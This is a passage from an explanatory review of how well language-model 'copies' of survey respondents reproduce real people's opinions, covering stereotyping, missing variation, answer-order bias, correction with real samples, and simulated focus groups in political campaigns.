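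The twins look better when compared with gradient-boosted trees. Peng and colleagues trained the trees on the same full records and some participants' real answers to the new question, then used them to predict everyone else's answers. The twins needed no answers to the new question, while the trees needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. A company that wants to know which of its customers are most likely to favour a new product could therefore use twins to rank them roughly as well as if it had questioned 180 of them and trained trees on their answers.

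Those 180 people's answers would also show the company how popular the product is overall, while the twins' averages are only about as good as asking ten people. Even with 650 people's answers, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The records seem to contain limited information about these outcomes, so a better model might not do much better with the same records.

### The person or the average

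A copy can score well just by predicting the average answer to each question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* checks how often researchers have ruled this out. Of 52 empirical papers that used copies in place of people, only six compared the copies with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported how well the average answers would have scored. The paper then compares the scores of copies from four earlier projects with the scores of the average answers.

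| Copies | Accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social-science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between rows, so figures can only be compared within a row. The last column gives the squared correlation between the real and copied answers after subtracting the item mean from both. The subtraction leaves how far each person, and each copy, departs from the average.

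The average answer to each question matched individuals' answers more closely than the models' copies did every time. But a researcher with a new question has no answers to average, so the copies could still be useful there.

People's answers are partly random, but that explains only part of what the copies fail to predict. When people in the Twin-2K-500 study answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variance in their differences from the average answer to each question was stable. The copies explained 5.3% of the total variance, less than a tenth of the stable share.

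Only 6.4 percentage points of the stable variance come from some people giving generally higher answers than others. The other 54.8 points are specific to particular questions, as when a man trusts most institutions but not the courts. The copies reproduced about a third of the general part and a tenth of the question-specific part.

In the mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its answers vary almost as much as real people's, but they matched individuals less often. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of people's, while the question-specific differences it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the total variance. With GPT-4.1-mini on the original Twin-2K-500 questions, recovery fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

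Park and colleagues' best prompted copies are an important exception, because they beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. This probably has more to do with how closely the profile relates to the test questions than with the newer model, since GPT-4o was only about four points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Their best copies were given the person's answers to well over a hundred other questions from the same survey. The mega-study's twins were given mostly personality and ability test results, then asked about algorithmic hiring and luxury goods.

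The Twin-2K-500 results fit this explanation. On ten items about participants' own support for policies, the copies recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific differences. On 29 other items they recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. Knowing a person's party and ideology helps a lot in predicting which policies she supports, but very little in predicting whether she falls for a trick question. The analysis can't fully separate missing information from a model's failure to use it, but some of the information was there, since a simple regression trained on the same records and other people's answers explained 15.4% of the differences on the original Twin-2K-500 questions, nearly three times as much as the copies did.

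### Opinions on other questions

Researchers can directly test the effect of the profile by giving a model some of a person's political opinions and asking it to predict others. Ku and colleagues did this with a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. For each person, the models received five demographic traits and the answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. They worked zero-shot, meaning they had no examples of individual respondents' answers to the target questions.

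Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave the right answer 52.1% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss 51.3% and Google's Gemma 3 47.6%. The random forest, which had learned from other respondents' answers, reached 58.3%. Ku and colleagues note that the best model got about 90% of the forest's score, but always giving the most common answer gets 80% of it. The forest scored 11.7 points higher than always giving the most common answer, and Qwen3.5 scored 5.5 points higher, so Qwen3.5 got a little under half of the improvement that the forest got from the profiles.

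How well the models did depended heavily on the subject:

| Question | Average of the three models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| How well the government handled COVID-19 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Next year's economy | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for the Democratic Progressive Party, 0 to 10 | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Independence or unification with China, 0 to 10 | 23.3% | 56.1% |

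The models matched the forest on the first question, where a person's own party usually determines the answer. Exact agreement is harder on an eleven-point scale, but that doesn't explain why the models did worse than the forest in the last row, because the forest used the same scale. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models hedge on Taiwan's most sensitive issue.

Hedging towards the middle doesn't fit the results well, because it should make a model's answers less varied, and the answers from Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss were more varied than the real ones. The forest could be exactly right 56% of the time only if a large share of people chose the same few points. The models may instead have spread people along the scale according to their party and national identity, when many of them had given the same answer.

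In the Dutch test by Jia and colleagues, from May 2026, personal information raised accuracy by only about five points. Accuracy was lowest on questions where opinions varied and for people whose pattern of answers was unusual. It didn't differ much by gender, age or household stage, so a check of demographic groups alone would have missed the problem. The copies were least reliable for the people who would need them most, since the average already describes people with typical views fairly well.

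Personal information helped more with the copies' overall distributions of answers, which came much closer to the real ones than those the model produced with no profile. Some of that gain is automatic, because without a profile the model receives the same prompt 500 times, with little to make its answers vary.

The copies also failed to reproduce which people resemble each other. Jia and colleagues clustered the respondents by their real answers and the copies by theirs, then compared the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. For the regular questionnaires, 9 of the 12 combinations of model and profile scored 0.000, and the best scored 0.133. A party strategist who used these copies to identify types of voter would find types that don't exist among the real people.

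### What would count as knowing the individual?

At a minimum, a copy should fit its own person better than it fits someone else. *Item-Mean Surrogates* tested this on the mega-study by randomly reassigning the twins among participants 10,000 times. The share of individual differences explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. The twins pass this test, so their small correlation with their own participants' answers isn't due to chance. But a demographic persona could pass too, because random reassignment will often give a young Democrat an old Republican's copy.

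A stricter test is whether a copy resembles the person more than it resembles her demographic type. Park and colleagues compared their copies' answers with those of a copy given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Copies built from a self-written paragraph matched this demographic copy 15.6 points more often than they matched the person, while copies built from the interview and survey together matched the person 3.6 points more often. The interview-and-survey copies also matched the person 73% of the time and a copy with no personal information 64% of the time. Copies given only demographics matched them 61% and 75% of the time, respectively. With enough relevant information, a current model can therefore match a person more closely than it matches her demographic stereotype on familiar survey questions, though not by much.

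In the Twin-2K-500 data, a person's own answer from about four weeks earlier recovered 58% of the stable question-specific differences, compared with 10% for the copy. An organisation that already has last month's answer is therefore better off using it. Copies are meant for questions the person has never answered, but a copy's profile is least likely to contain anything relevant to those questions.

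None of these studies tests whether a copy would change its answers for the same reasons as the person. The woman in the earlier example opposes a fuel tax because she drives forty miles to work. A copy can match her answer, predict it better than the item mean does, and differ from other Republican women her age because her record contains other complaints about taxes. If she found a job near home, she might stop minding the tax, and the copy would have to change its answer to keep matching hers. To test this, researchers would have to follow people through such changes, update the copies with the new facts, and check whether the copies' answers moved in the same direction as the people's.

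## Where do the errors fall, and what causes them?

Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether the woman's copy opposes the fuel tax because of her party rather than her drive to work, but they might be able to tell from the answers of thousands of copies. They can measure how strongly each trait predicts people's answers and how strongly it predicts the copies' answers, then compare the two.

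### Too much weight on a few traits

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) made this comparison using the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which put 30 policy questions to more than 17,000 Americans. The abstract lists 18 models, but the tables include about 30, from small open models to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models relied heavily on a respondent's party on every issue, but there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately.

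The researchers also used the answers to all 30 questions to place people and their copies on a single left–right scale. On this scale, 26 of 27 models made the parties look more polarised than they are, and 22 of them more than doubled the polarisation. The largest models typically exaggerated it by about 260%, compared with 120% to 160% for the smallest.

Every model estimated support for policies less accurately among Republicans than among Democrats. Depending on the model, the median error was 19 to 34 percentage points for Republicans and 8 to 21 for Democrats. Pew's digital twins were also less accurate for Republicans.

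The paper's title suggests three explanations. A model might infer a person's view from the whole profile, remember published survey results, or apply a stereotype. The paper is an unfinished draft that doesn't test these separately, so its main evidence is the weight the models put on party, which points to stereotypes. Memory alone is a poor explanation, because a model that remembered survey results from 2021 should have got Republicans' overall support for these policies roughly right.

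The draft has only limited evidence for its conclusion that models struggle with rare groups. The evidence comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. The model's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for Republicans in general (30 points). But it identified the majority position correctly on only half the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 80% for all Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so some of their real majorities are uncertain.

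Models also overuse traits other than party. In the European data that Suchecki and Florès used, a person's profile accounts for 19% of the variance in real answers. In the copies, the profile produced variation equal to 62% of the variance in real answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Personal values accounted for most of this variation, and the models tended to rely on whichever part of the profile was closest in meaning to the question.

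This error can occur even when the total amount of variation looks realistic. By the same figures, Gemini's answers varied nearly nine tenths as much as people's in total, but about 70% of that variation came from the profile. Copies of two people with the same profile seldom disagree, even though the people themselves often do.

One possible remedy is to leave the dominant traits out of the profile. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three strongest, the variation produced by the profile fell by about half, but the models then relied on a few of the remaining traits. When only the strongest trait was missing, the second strongest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

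Leaving traits out can also make the copies much less accurate. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, describe a follow-up to the early voting test by Argyle and colleagues. Accuracy in the follow-up fell from over 90% to slightly over 60% when party and ideology were left out. Party predicts votes, so it makes sense for a model to use it, but it is a mistake to infer someone's opinion from party alone on questions where party members disagree.

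### Describing people from outside

A model can also misrepresent a group because it learned about the group from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this in studies with 3,200 participants. Some answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 then answered as members of the same groups, and the researchers used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

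When asked what life is like for a group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On subjects where identity matters less directly, such as immigration, their answers were closer to outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people but only 15 of 48 for white people. The pattern disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

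For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person has no particular reason to bring up their eyesight when asked about immigration, though a sighted person imagining blindness might well start with it.

Naming an identity in the prompt can cause this error. People seldom mention their own race or disability when they write about politics, so most of what they write isn't linked to those traits in the training text. When a text does contain the words "a blind person", someone else may have written it. The model therefore learns which words appear with the label, and these may differ from the words people with that label would use. This would also explain the result for white people, who rarely mention that they are white, although other people do.

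The same process could contribute to the exaggerated gap between the parties. Shor and colleagues point out that people also misjudge how extreme their political opponents are, and a model trained on what people write about their opponents could repeat the mistake.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried replacing the label with a name, such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "a Black man", because online text is more often linked to its author's name than to the author's race. This often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, but a gap remained. Names can't help with people who have impaired vision or are non-binary, because a name doesn't reveal either trait, and both groups were among those the models misrepresented most consistently. The results need repeating on current models.

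### Too little variation

Bisbee and colleagues' early test on the American National Election Studies showed that a model's answers can mislead a researcher by varying too little, even when their averages are nearly right. Suppose she wants to know whether the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one has grown since 2012. She would need only 33 people to be 99% sure of detecting the change if she relied on ChatGPT's answers. The real answers vary much more and show a smaller change, so she would need about 300.

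How strongly a trait predicted feelings also differed significantly between the copies and the real respondents in 48% of cases. In about a third of those cases the direction was wrong, so that a trait that went with warmer feelings among people went with cooler ones among the copies.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured how often opinion was nearly unanimous within 395 small groups defined by sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, more than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the real groups and 80% of the groups GPT-4 simulated. On immigration, the same was true of 30% of the real groups and close to 100% of the simulated ones. The figures for the real groups are probably too high, because the survey averaged only about 16 people per group, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. The models may therefore have exaggerated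 agreement even more than these figures suggest.

The problem also appears outside politics. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to copy 9,249 Americans who had said in a 2012 survey which of 17 kinds of music they liked. On average, the people liked 24% of the kinds, while the copies liked 40% to 46%, depending on the model. About half of the people liked classic rock, compared with at least 95% of each model's copies.

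Musical taste was also linked far more closely to race among the copies than among real people. With other traits held constant, white people were about 4 points less likely than others to like reggae, but their copies were about 40 points less likely to. The copies also sometimes understated differences that went against a stereotype. Women were about 5 points more likely than men to like country music, but that difference almost vanished among the copies.

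The copies matched white, richer and better-educated people slightly worse than others, the reverse of what the mega-study found for its digital twins. It is unsafe to assume that a copy is accurate for a group just because a lot of online text comes from that group.

### Relations between answers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the same tastes go together among the copies as among people. They measured the link between each pair of genres on a scale from 0, for no relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. The average was similar, at 0.264 among people and 0.247 among the copies, but the pairs with strong links among people were not the ones with strong links among the copies. The correlation between the two sets of links was only 0.06.

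The link between hip-hop and bluegrass, for example, was 0.07 among people and 0.61 among the copies. For blues and classic rock, the link fell from 0.40 to 0.04. Under-dispersion explains part of that fall, since a taste shared by nearly every copy can't do much to distinguish blues fans from anyone else.

The links between copies' political and social attitudes tend to be too strong. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and found that the copies' opinions were much more tightly connected than people's. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports the same pattern in 98.2% of 738 comparisons across several kinds of data. The median correlation between answers to pairs of opinion questions was 0.127 among people,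 0.476 with Claude Opus 5 and between 0.64 and 0.70 with three open models.

That paper's title suggests one possible cause. When a model answers several questions in one text, its earlier answers become part of its input, and it may make the later ones fit them. Asking each question in a fresh prompt would prevent this, but then only the profile would connect the answers, and people's opinions are also connected in ways their profiles don't capture.

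Models can also make links too weak or reverse their direction, as *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found. In one test of choices between gambles, the correlation between people's choices and their skill with numbers was about 0.28, but it was only 0.11 for copies that an OpenAI model made from demographic profiles. Weakening every link by the same amount to correct for exaggeration would therefore make some of them less accurate.

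*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting it as a failure when synthetic answers show a clearer pattern than people's do, because the copy is supposed to reproduce the untidiness of people's answers.

### What causes the missing variation?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the training objective, which they argue rewards a model for producing the likelier text. Li, Li and Qiu make a related argument with a proof. If a share $p_i$ of a group holds view $i$, and the model gives that view with probability $q_i$, the expected share of matches is

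$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share holding the most common view. The model reaches this maximum by always giving the most common view.

The proof is correct, but language models don't learn from text by maximising matches. They use the logarithmic penalty described earlier, which is lowest when the copy's split matches the real one. In a group that splits 70 to 30, the two rules give these scores:

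| Copy's split | Expected matches | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 58% | 0.61 |
| 95–5 | 68% | 0.93 |
| 100–0 | 70% | infinite |

Rewarding matches would lead a model to exaggerate the majority, but the logarithmic penalty wouldn't. The basic training objective doesn't explain the missing variation by itself. The cause could be one-sided text or a later stage of training that rewards something else.

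The text that models learn from is probably one-sided in some areas. Ma and colleagues suggest that the internet has many statements about culture, such as "opera is for the elite" and "hip-hop is for the young", but little about which combinations of music ordinary people listen to. That would help explain why models do better on party politics, where people often state their positions in public.

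Some errors may also come from preference training, a later stage in which a chatbot learns to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Suchecki and Florès cite research in which it made models' output much less varied, but caution that this doesn't prove it caused the problem in the models they tested. Ma and colleagues think it might explain why the copies say they like so much music, because training that rewards agreeable answers could make a model say yes too often. Their study can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the training text.

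Always taking the model's likeliest answer also removes variation, whatever the model has learned. Sampling answers at random from the model's probabilities avoids this loss, but Suchecki and Florès found that repeated answers added only 12% of the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. Most of the variation these models lacked was therefore missing from the probabilities themselves.

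### Attempts to restore it

Raising the temperature makes a model's less likely answers more common. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that this reduced the flattening of groups without removing it. A more basic problem is that a higher temperature adds disagreement everywhere, including where people agree. A temperature of $T$ changes the odds between two answers from $o$ to $o^{1/T}$, so a copy that splits 95 to 5 at a temperature of 1 would split 81 to 19 at 2, and 70 to 30 at about 3.5. But the copy of a second group that really does split 95 to 5 would also come out as 70 to 30.

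Li, Li and Qiu suggest asking about many narrower groups and combining the answers. To find out what men think about abortion, a researcher would ask the model about men of each race, education level and religion, then weight the answers by the size of each group. This made GPT-4's answers more varied. With sex, race and education in the profile, its most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice, which was also the most common answer in the real survey. But adding religion changed GPT-4's most common answer to saying that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

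Fine-tuning on real answers can also restore variation, but as the mega-study showed, the model may assign that variation to the wrong people. None of these repairs supplies the information needed to assign it correctly.

### The order and labels of the options

Some apparent opinions are only a preference for an answer's letter. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models without giving them a profile. How evenly a model spread its answers hardly depended on the question, whereas people split almost evenly on whether they are male or female and mostly answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

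To find out why, the researchers shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for. If A is "male" and B is "female", the model appears to report 80% men. If the two are swapped, it appears to report 20%. The average across the two orders is 50%. Chance would also give A 50% of the time, so the model's bias towards A is 30 points. For questions with up to six options, the researchers tried every possible order, except with OpenAI's models, where cost limited them to 50 orders.

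All the models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled A, and it was generally strongest in the smallest models. They still favoured A when the researchers moved that letter elsewhere in the list, so this bias differs from people's tendency to favour options near the top. When the researchers averaged the answers over the different orders, they were close to evenly spread on every question, which left very little that could count as an opinion.

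This casts doubt on earlier studies of whose views a model's answers match by default. If the answers are nearly random, they will look most like those of whichever group is most evenly divided, even if the model has learned nothing about that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on opinion surveys as well as on the census questions.

Their results seem to contradict the evidence of too little variation, but the set-ups differ. They read the probabilities of models that had no profile, many of which had no chatbot training. Copies made by giving a chatbot a profile usually show too little variation. In both cases, the amount of disagreement in the model's answers is a poor guide to how much people disagree.

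The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, and both still favoured A. The test can't show whether the models of 2026 do. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, instruction training brought the answers closer to the census, which suggests that the effect may have weakened since. Newer models are still sensitive to form in other ways. Huang and Lee found this when they changed the prompt, and da Silva and colleagues found it when they used different ways of reading off answers.

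The order of the facts in a profile can also change the estimates. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders. The highest and lowest estimates of support were at least ten points apart on 13 of the 30 issues, and almost 20 points apart on one abortion question. But those gaps are between the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was only about 2 points on most issues.

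Researchers can correct for order effects with little extra work. A question with four options needs only four versions to put every answer under every letter once, and averaging the results removes the preference for a letter. But if the model has no information about the group, the average will be an even spread across the answers.

### A minority of 30%

Suppose 700 of a party's 1,000 members support a policy and 300 oppose it, but a synthetic sample of the party contains 950 supporters and 50 opponents.

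The researcher can first check the form of the question by swapping the two options. If the copies reported 950 supporters and 50 opponents before the swap and the reverse after it, they were choosing a letter regardless of the answer attached to it. Averaging the two versions then gives 500 to 500, which makes the minority look much larger than it is. If the copies still report 950 to 50, the order of the options didn't cause the error.

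In that case, under-dispersion has removed five of every six opponents of the policy. Two real members chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time, but two copies would disagree less than 10% of the time. A discussion group of 20 real members would almost always include an opponent, while a group of 20 copies would have no one to argue against the policy about 36% of the time.

Stereotyping affects who the remaining opponents are. Suppose 100 of the members are young and 45 of them oppose the policy, while 255 of the 900 older members do. A model that associates opposition with youth might make all 50 of its opponents young. The copies would then put opposition at 50% among young members, close to the real 45%, but at zero among older members, instead of the real 28%. An organiser using these copies to find opponents would look only among the young and miss 255 of the 300.

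## Can real answers correct a flawed copy?

The copies of the party's 1,000 members put support for the policy at 95%, when the real figure was 70%. An organiser could discover the error by asking 100 members chosen at random. About 70 of them would say yes, compared with about 95 of their copies, so she could subtract 25 points from the copies' overall figure to get close to the real one. But she could also estimate support at about 70% from the 100 real answers alone. The copies are useful only if they make that estimate more precise, which depends on how well they distinguish one member from another.

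### How the correction works

Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference, a name Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, it follows the same logic as the difference estimator, a much older tool in survey statistics. Broska, Howes and van Loon brought prediction-powered inference into sociology in 2025 as the "mixed subjects design".

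Suppose a city has profiles of 10,000 residents, and a model predicts that 62% of them would say yes to a new policy. The city also picks 400 of these residents at random and asks them. The model predicted 61% for the 400, but only 55% say yes. Its predictions were 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 62 − 6 = 56%.

In symbols, let $c$ be a predicted answer and $h$ a real one, with $N$ people in the large group and $n$ in the sample:

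$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - c_i)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average gap between real and predicted answers. Because the sample is random, its average gap is an unbiased estimate of the average gap in the whole group. The corrected estimate is therefore right on average, however wrong the model's predictions are.

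Rearranging the formula shows what the model contributes:

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + (\bar c_N - \bar c_n)$$

The city starts from the 55% who really said yes and adds 62 − 61 = 1 point. If the model had predicted 82% and 81%, the estimate would still be 56%. The model contributes only the difference between its two predictions, which suggests that the 400 people in the sample are slightly less favourable than the 10,000 they came from.

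### Why the gain depends on individuals

That hint is useful only if the model gives higher predictions for people who really are more likely to say yes. If its predictions are unrelated to people's answers, the one-point adjustment is noise. Researchers therefore multiply it by a weight, $\lambda$, which they estimate from the sample. When $N$ is very large, the variance of the corrected estimate is

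$$\frac{s_h^2 - 2\lambda\, r\, s_h s_c + \lambda^2 s_c^2}{n}$$

where $s_h$ and $s_c$ are the standard deviations of the real and predicted answers and $r$ is the correlation between them across people. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = r s_h/s_c$, and substituting that value leaves $s_h^2(1-r^2)/n$. A survey without a model has a variance of $s_h^2/n$, so the $n$ real answers are now as precise as

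$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

real answers would be without a model. This number is the effective sample size. For the city's 400 residents, it works out as follows:

| Correlation $r$ | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 0.2 | 417 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.4 | 476 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.6 | 625 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | ±2.9 points |

With 10,000 predictions instead of an unlimited number, the effective sample size falls from 625 interviews to about 611. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which would add the equivalent of 17 interviews here. Halving the margin of error would require a correlation of 0.87.

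The copies that score best on other measures may be useless for this purpose. Copy A in the ten-person example had the highest accuracy but would add nothing to a real sample, because it gave everyone the same answer. Copy B would add a great deal once the correction removed its one-point error.

### Results with mixed samples

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, published in November 2026, tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large American survey. The large group was more than 3 million people in the American Community Survey, whose demographic traits are public but who never answered these questions. The table gives the average increase in effective sample size.

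| Source of the predictions | Opinion questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier surveys | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical model trained on the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents that year, so the best language model helped as much as about 100 more interviews at most, and the best statistical model as much as about 270. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after accounting for age and education.

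The gains varied widely between questions. The largest on the General Social Survey, of 21% to 23%, were for computer use, marijuana legalization, home ownership and social class, while demographic traits predicted many political and social attitudes poorly. Richer profiles might do better, but the researcher would need them for the large group as well as the sample.

Statistical models stop outperforming language models when they have few past answers to learn from. On people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about the same as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. With only 100 answers, the statistical model's correlation was 0.33.

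*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* used much smaller samples, with 100 real answers to each of three questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Four ways of simulating the answers gave averages off by 35% to 86% of the true value. After correction with a tuned weight, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%.

Most of that improvement came from the real answers, since 100 randomly chosen people give a roughly correct average without any model. The best weights were only about 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the predictions hardly affected the second estimate. The effective sample size rose by 1% to 6% on the two opinion questions and by up to 14% on diet. Giving the predictions full weight reduced precision in every case, equivalent to losing 14% to 73% of the real answers. According to the formula, full weight ($\lambda = 1$)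 increases the variance whenever $s_c$ is more than $2rs_h$.

In the same study, the error was lowest when 200 of 1,000 real answers were used to fine-tune the model and the other 800 to correct it. A researcher can't use the same answers for both, because a model usually fits the answers it trained on better than other answers, which makes the gap between the model's answers and real ones look too small.

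None of this applies to a researcher who simply adds synthetic respondents to real ones. If the city pooled its 400 real answers with 600 synthetic ones at 62%, it would get 59%, and with 10,000 synthetic answers, nearly 62%. Pooling brings the model's error into the estimate, whereas the correction removes it. 50+1 reports that Qualtrics, a large survey software company, announced in March 2026 that clients could combine human and synthetic panels on one platform. Whether clients gain anything from this depends on whether they pool the answers or use the real ones to correct the synthetic ones.

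### When the correction fails

The method relies on a random sample, or on weights that correct for any departure from randomness. Suppose supporters of the city's policy are more likely to answer, and 61% of the 400 say yes instead of 55%. The measured gap is then zero, and the city would report 62% and think it had confirmed that the model was accurate. Prediction-powered inference doesn't correct for people who refuse to answer or whom the survey can't reach. The profiles must also describe the same population in the same way in both files. If one file records personal income and the other household income, the model's errors won't cancel out.

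Small groups are also hard to correct. A group that makes up a tenth of the city's sample has only 40 members, so its estimate has a margin of error of about 15 points, and a correlation of 0.6 would reduce that only to about 12. Applying the overall correction to every group instead can make some estimates worse. If the model is 12 points too high for young people and right about older ones, and the groups are the same size, subtracting 6 points from both leaves the estimate for young people 6 points too high and makes the one for older people 6 points too low. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, one overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups tested but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

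Researchers can't measure the gap between a model's answers and real ones on a question nobody has answered. They could use the gap from a similar question, but only by assuming that the model makes the same mistake on both. That assumption didn't hold for Verasight's Senate forecasts, which were wrong by different amounts in different states.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no single minimum number of real answers makes every synthetic sample safe, because the number needed depends on the response rate, how much people's answers vary and which subgroup the researcher is interested in, among other things.

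### How many people is a model worth on its own?

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) proposed a way to estimate how many real people a model is worth when its answers aren't corrected with real ones. For each of a set of questions whose real results are known, they calculate a confidence interval from the first $k$ simulated answers and check whether it contains the real result. The intervals shrink as $k$ grows, and at some point too many of them miss the real result. The largest $k$ that avoids this is roughly the number of people the model is worth. In their illustration, the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%, and the interval no longer contains the true share from about 18 simulated answers onwards.

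Several models' worth varied substantially between a survey of social opinions and an educational test. An estimate of a model's worth on a new question is reliable only to the extent that the question resembles those used to make the estimate.

A random sample of $k$ people has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the true share. A model whose typical error is $d$ is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of $p(1-p)/d^2$ people. When opinion is evenly divided, a model with an error of 5 points is as accurate as a sample of 100 people, and one with an error of 10 points is as accurate as a sample of 25.

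### Uses that don't need an estimate of opinion

Some uses don't require the copies to be right about how many people hold an opinion. A researcher can give a draft questionnaire to a few hundred copies to check that follow-up questions reach the right people and that no obvious answer option is missing. Copies are probably worse at showing that a question is confusing, because they rarely answer "don't know" and make fewer mistakes than people do.

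Language models can also help a researcher choose which ideas to test on people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The model was good at ranking messages by their effect, but it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A researcher with ten vaccination messages and money to test three could use such a ranking to choose the three, provided that tests on real people then decide between them.

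### Simulated focus groups in election campaigns

Campaigns want the same help with their messages, and some people have promised them much more. In April 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* quoted a political strategist who had put questions to "synthetic swing voters" and found their answers indistinguishable from real people's. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* argued early on that a campaign can ask simulated constituents about something new, ask follow-up questions immediately, and generate answers for groups too small to poll.

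*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for when a political party can use a simulated focus group, starting with what the group is for. If the party wants to observe how people work out what they think by talking to each other, the researchers rule out simulation at any level of risk, because models tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. If it wants to compare messages, simulation may be acceptable, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how closely the simulated voters are based on data about real ones. Brainstorming inside the party is low-risk. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli gives deciding whether to enter an alliance as an example of a high-risk use.

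Human focus groups usually have only six to ten people, so a simulated group of that size can easily leave out a minority. A group of eight copies from the party that split 700 to 300 would include no opponent of the policy about two-thirds of the time.

In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a column for campaign professionals, Allen Porter (2026) objects that synthetic answers are predictions rather than answers voters gave, and that they are easy to mistake for evidence because they sound plausible. He imagines a campaign manager asking a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters think. Opinion may have just changed, and nobody has yet collected answers that could correct the model.

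Human focus groups have weaknesses too, as Novelli and colleagues acknowledge. The groups are small and not random, one loud participant can dominate them, and party factions already use their findings selectively. Cheap simulations could make this selective use worse, since a faction could run them until one gave the result it wanted. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that politicians help shape what the public thinks about, so if they take their picture of the public from AI and repeat it back, the public debate will have something artificial at its core.

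### What firms have to disclose

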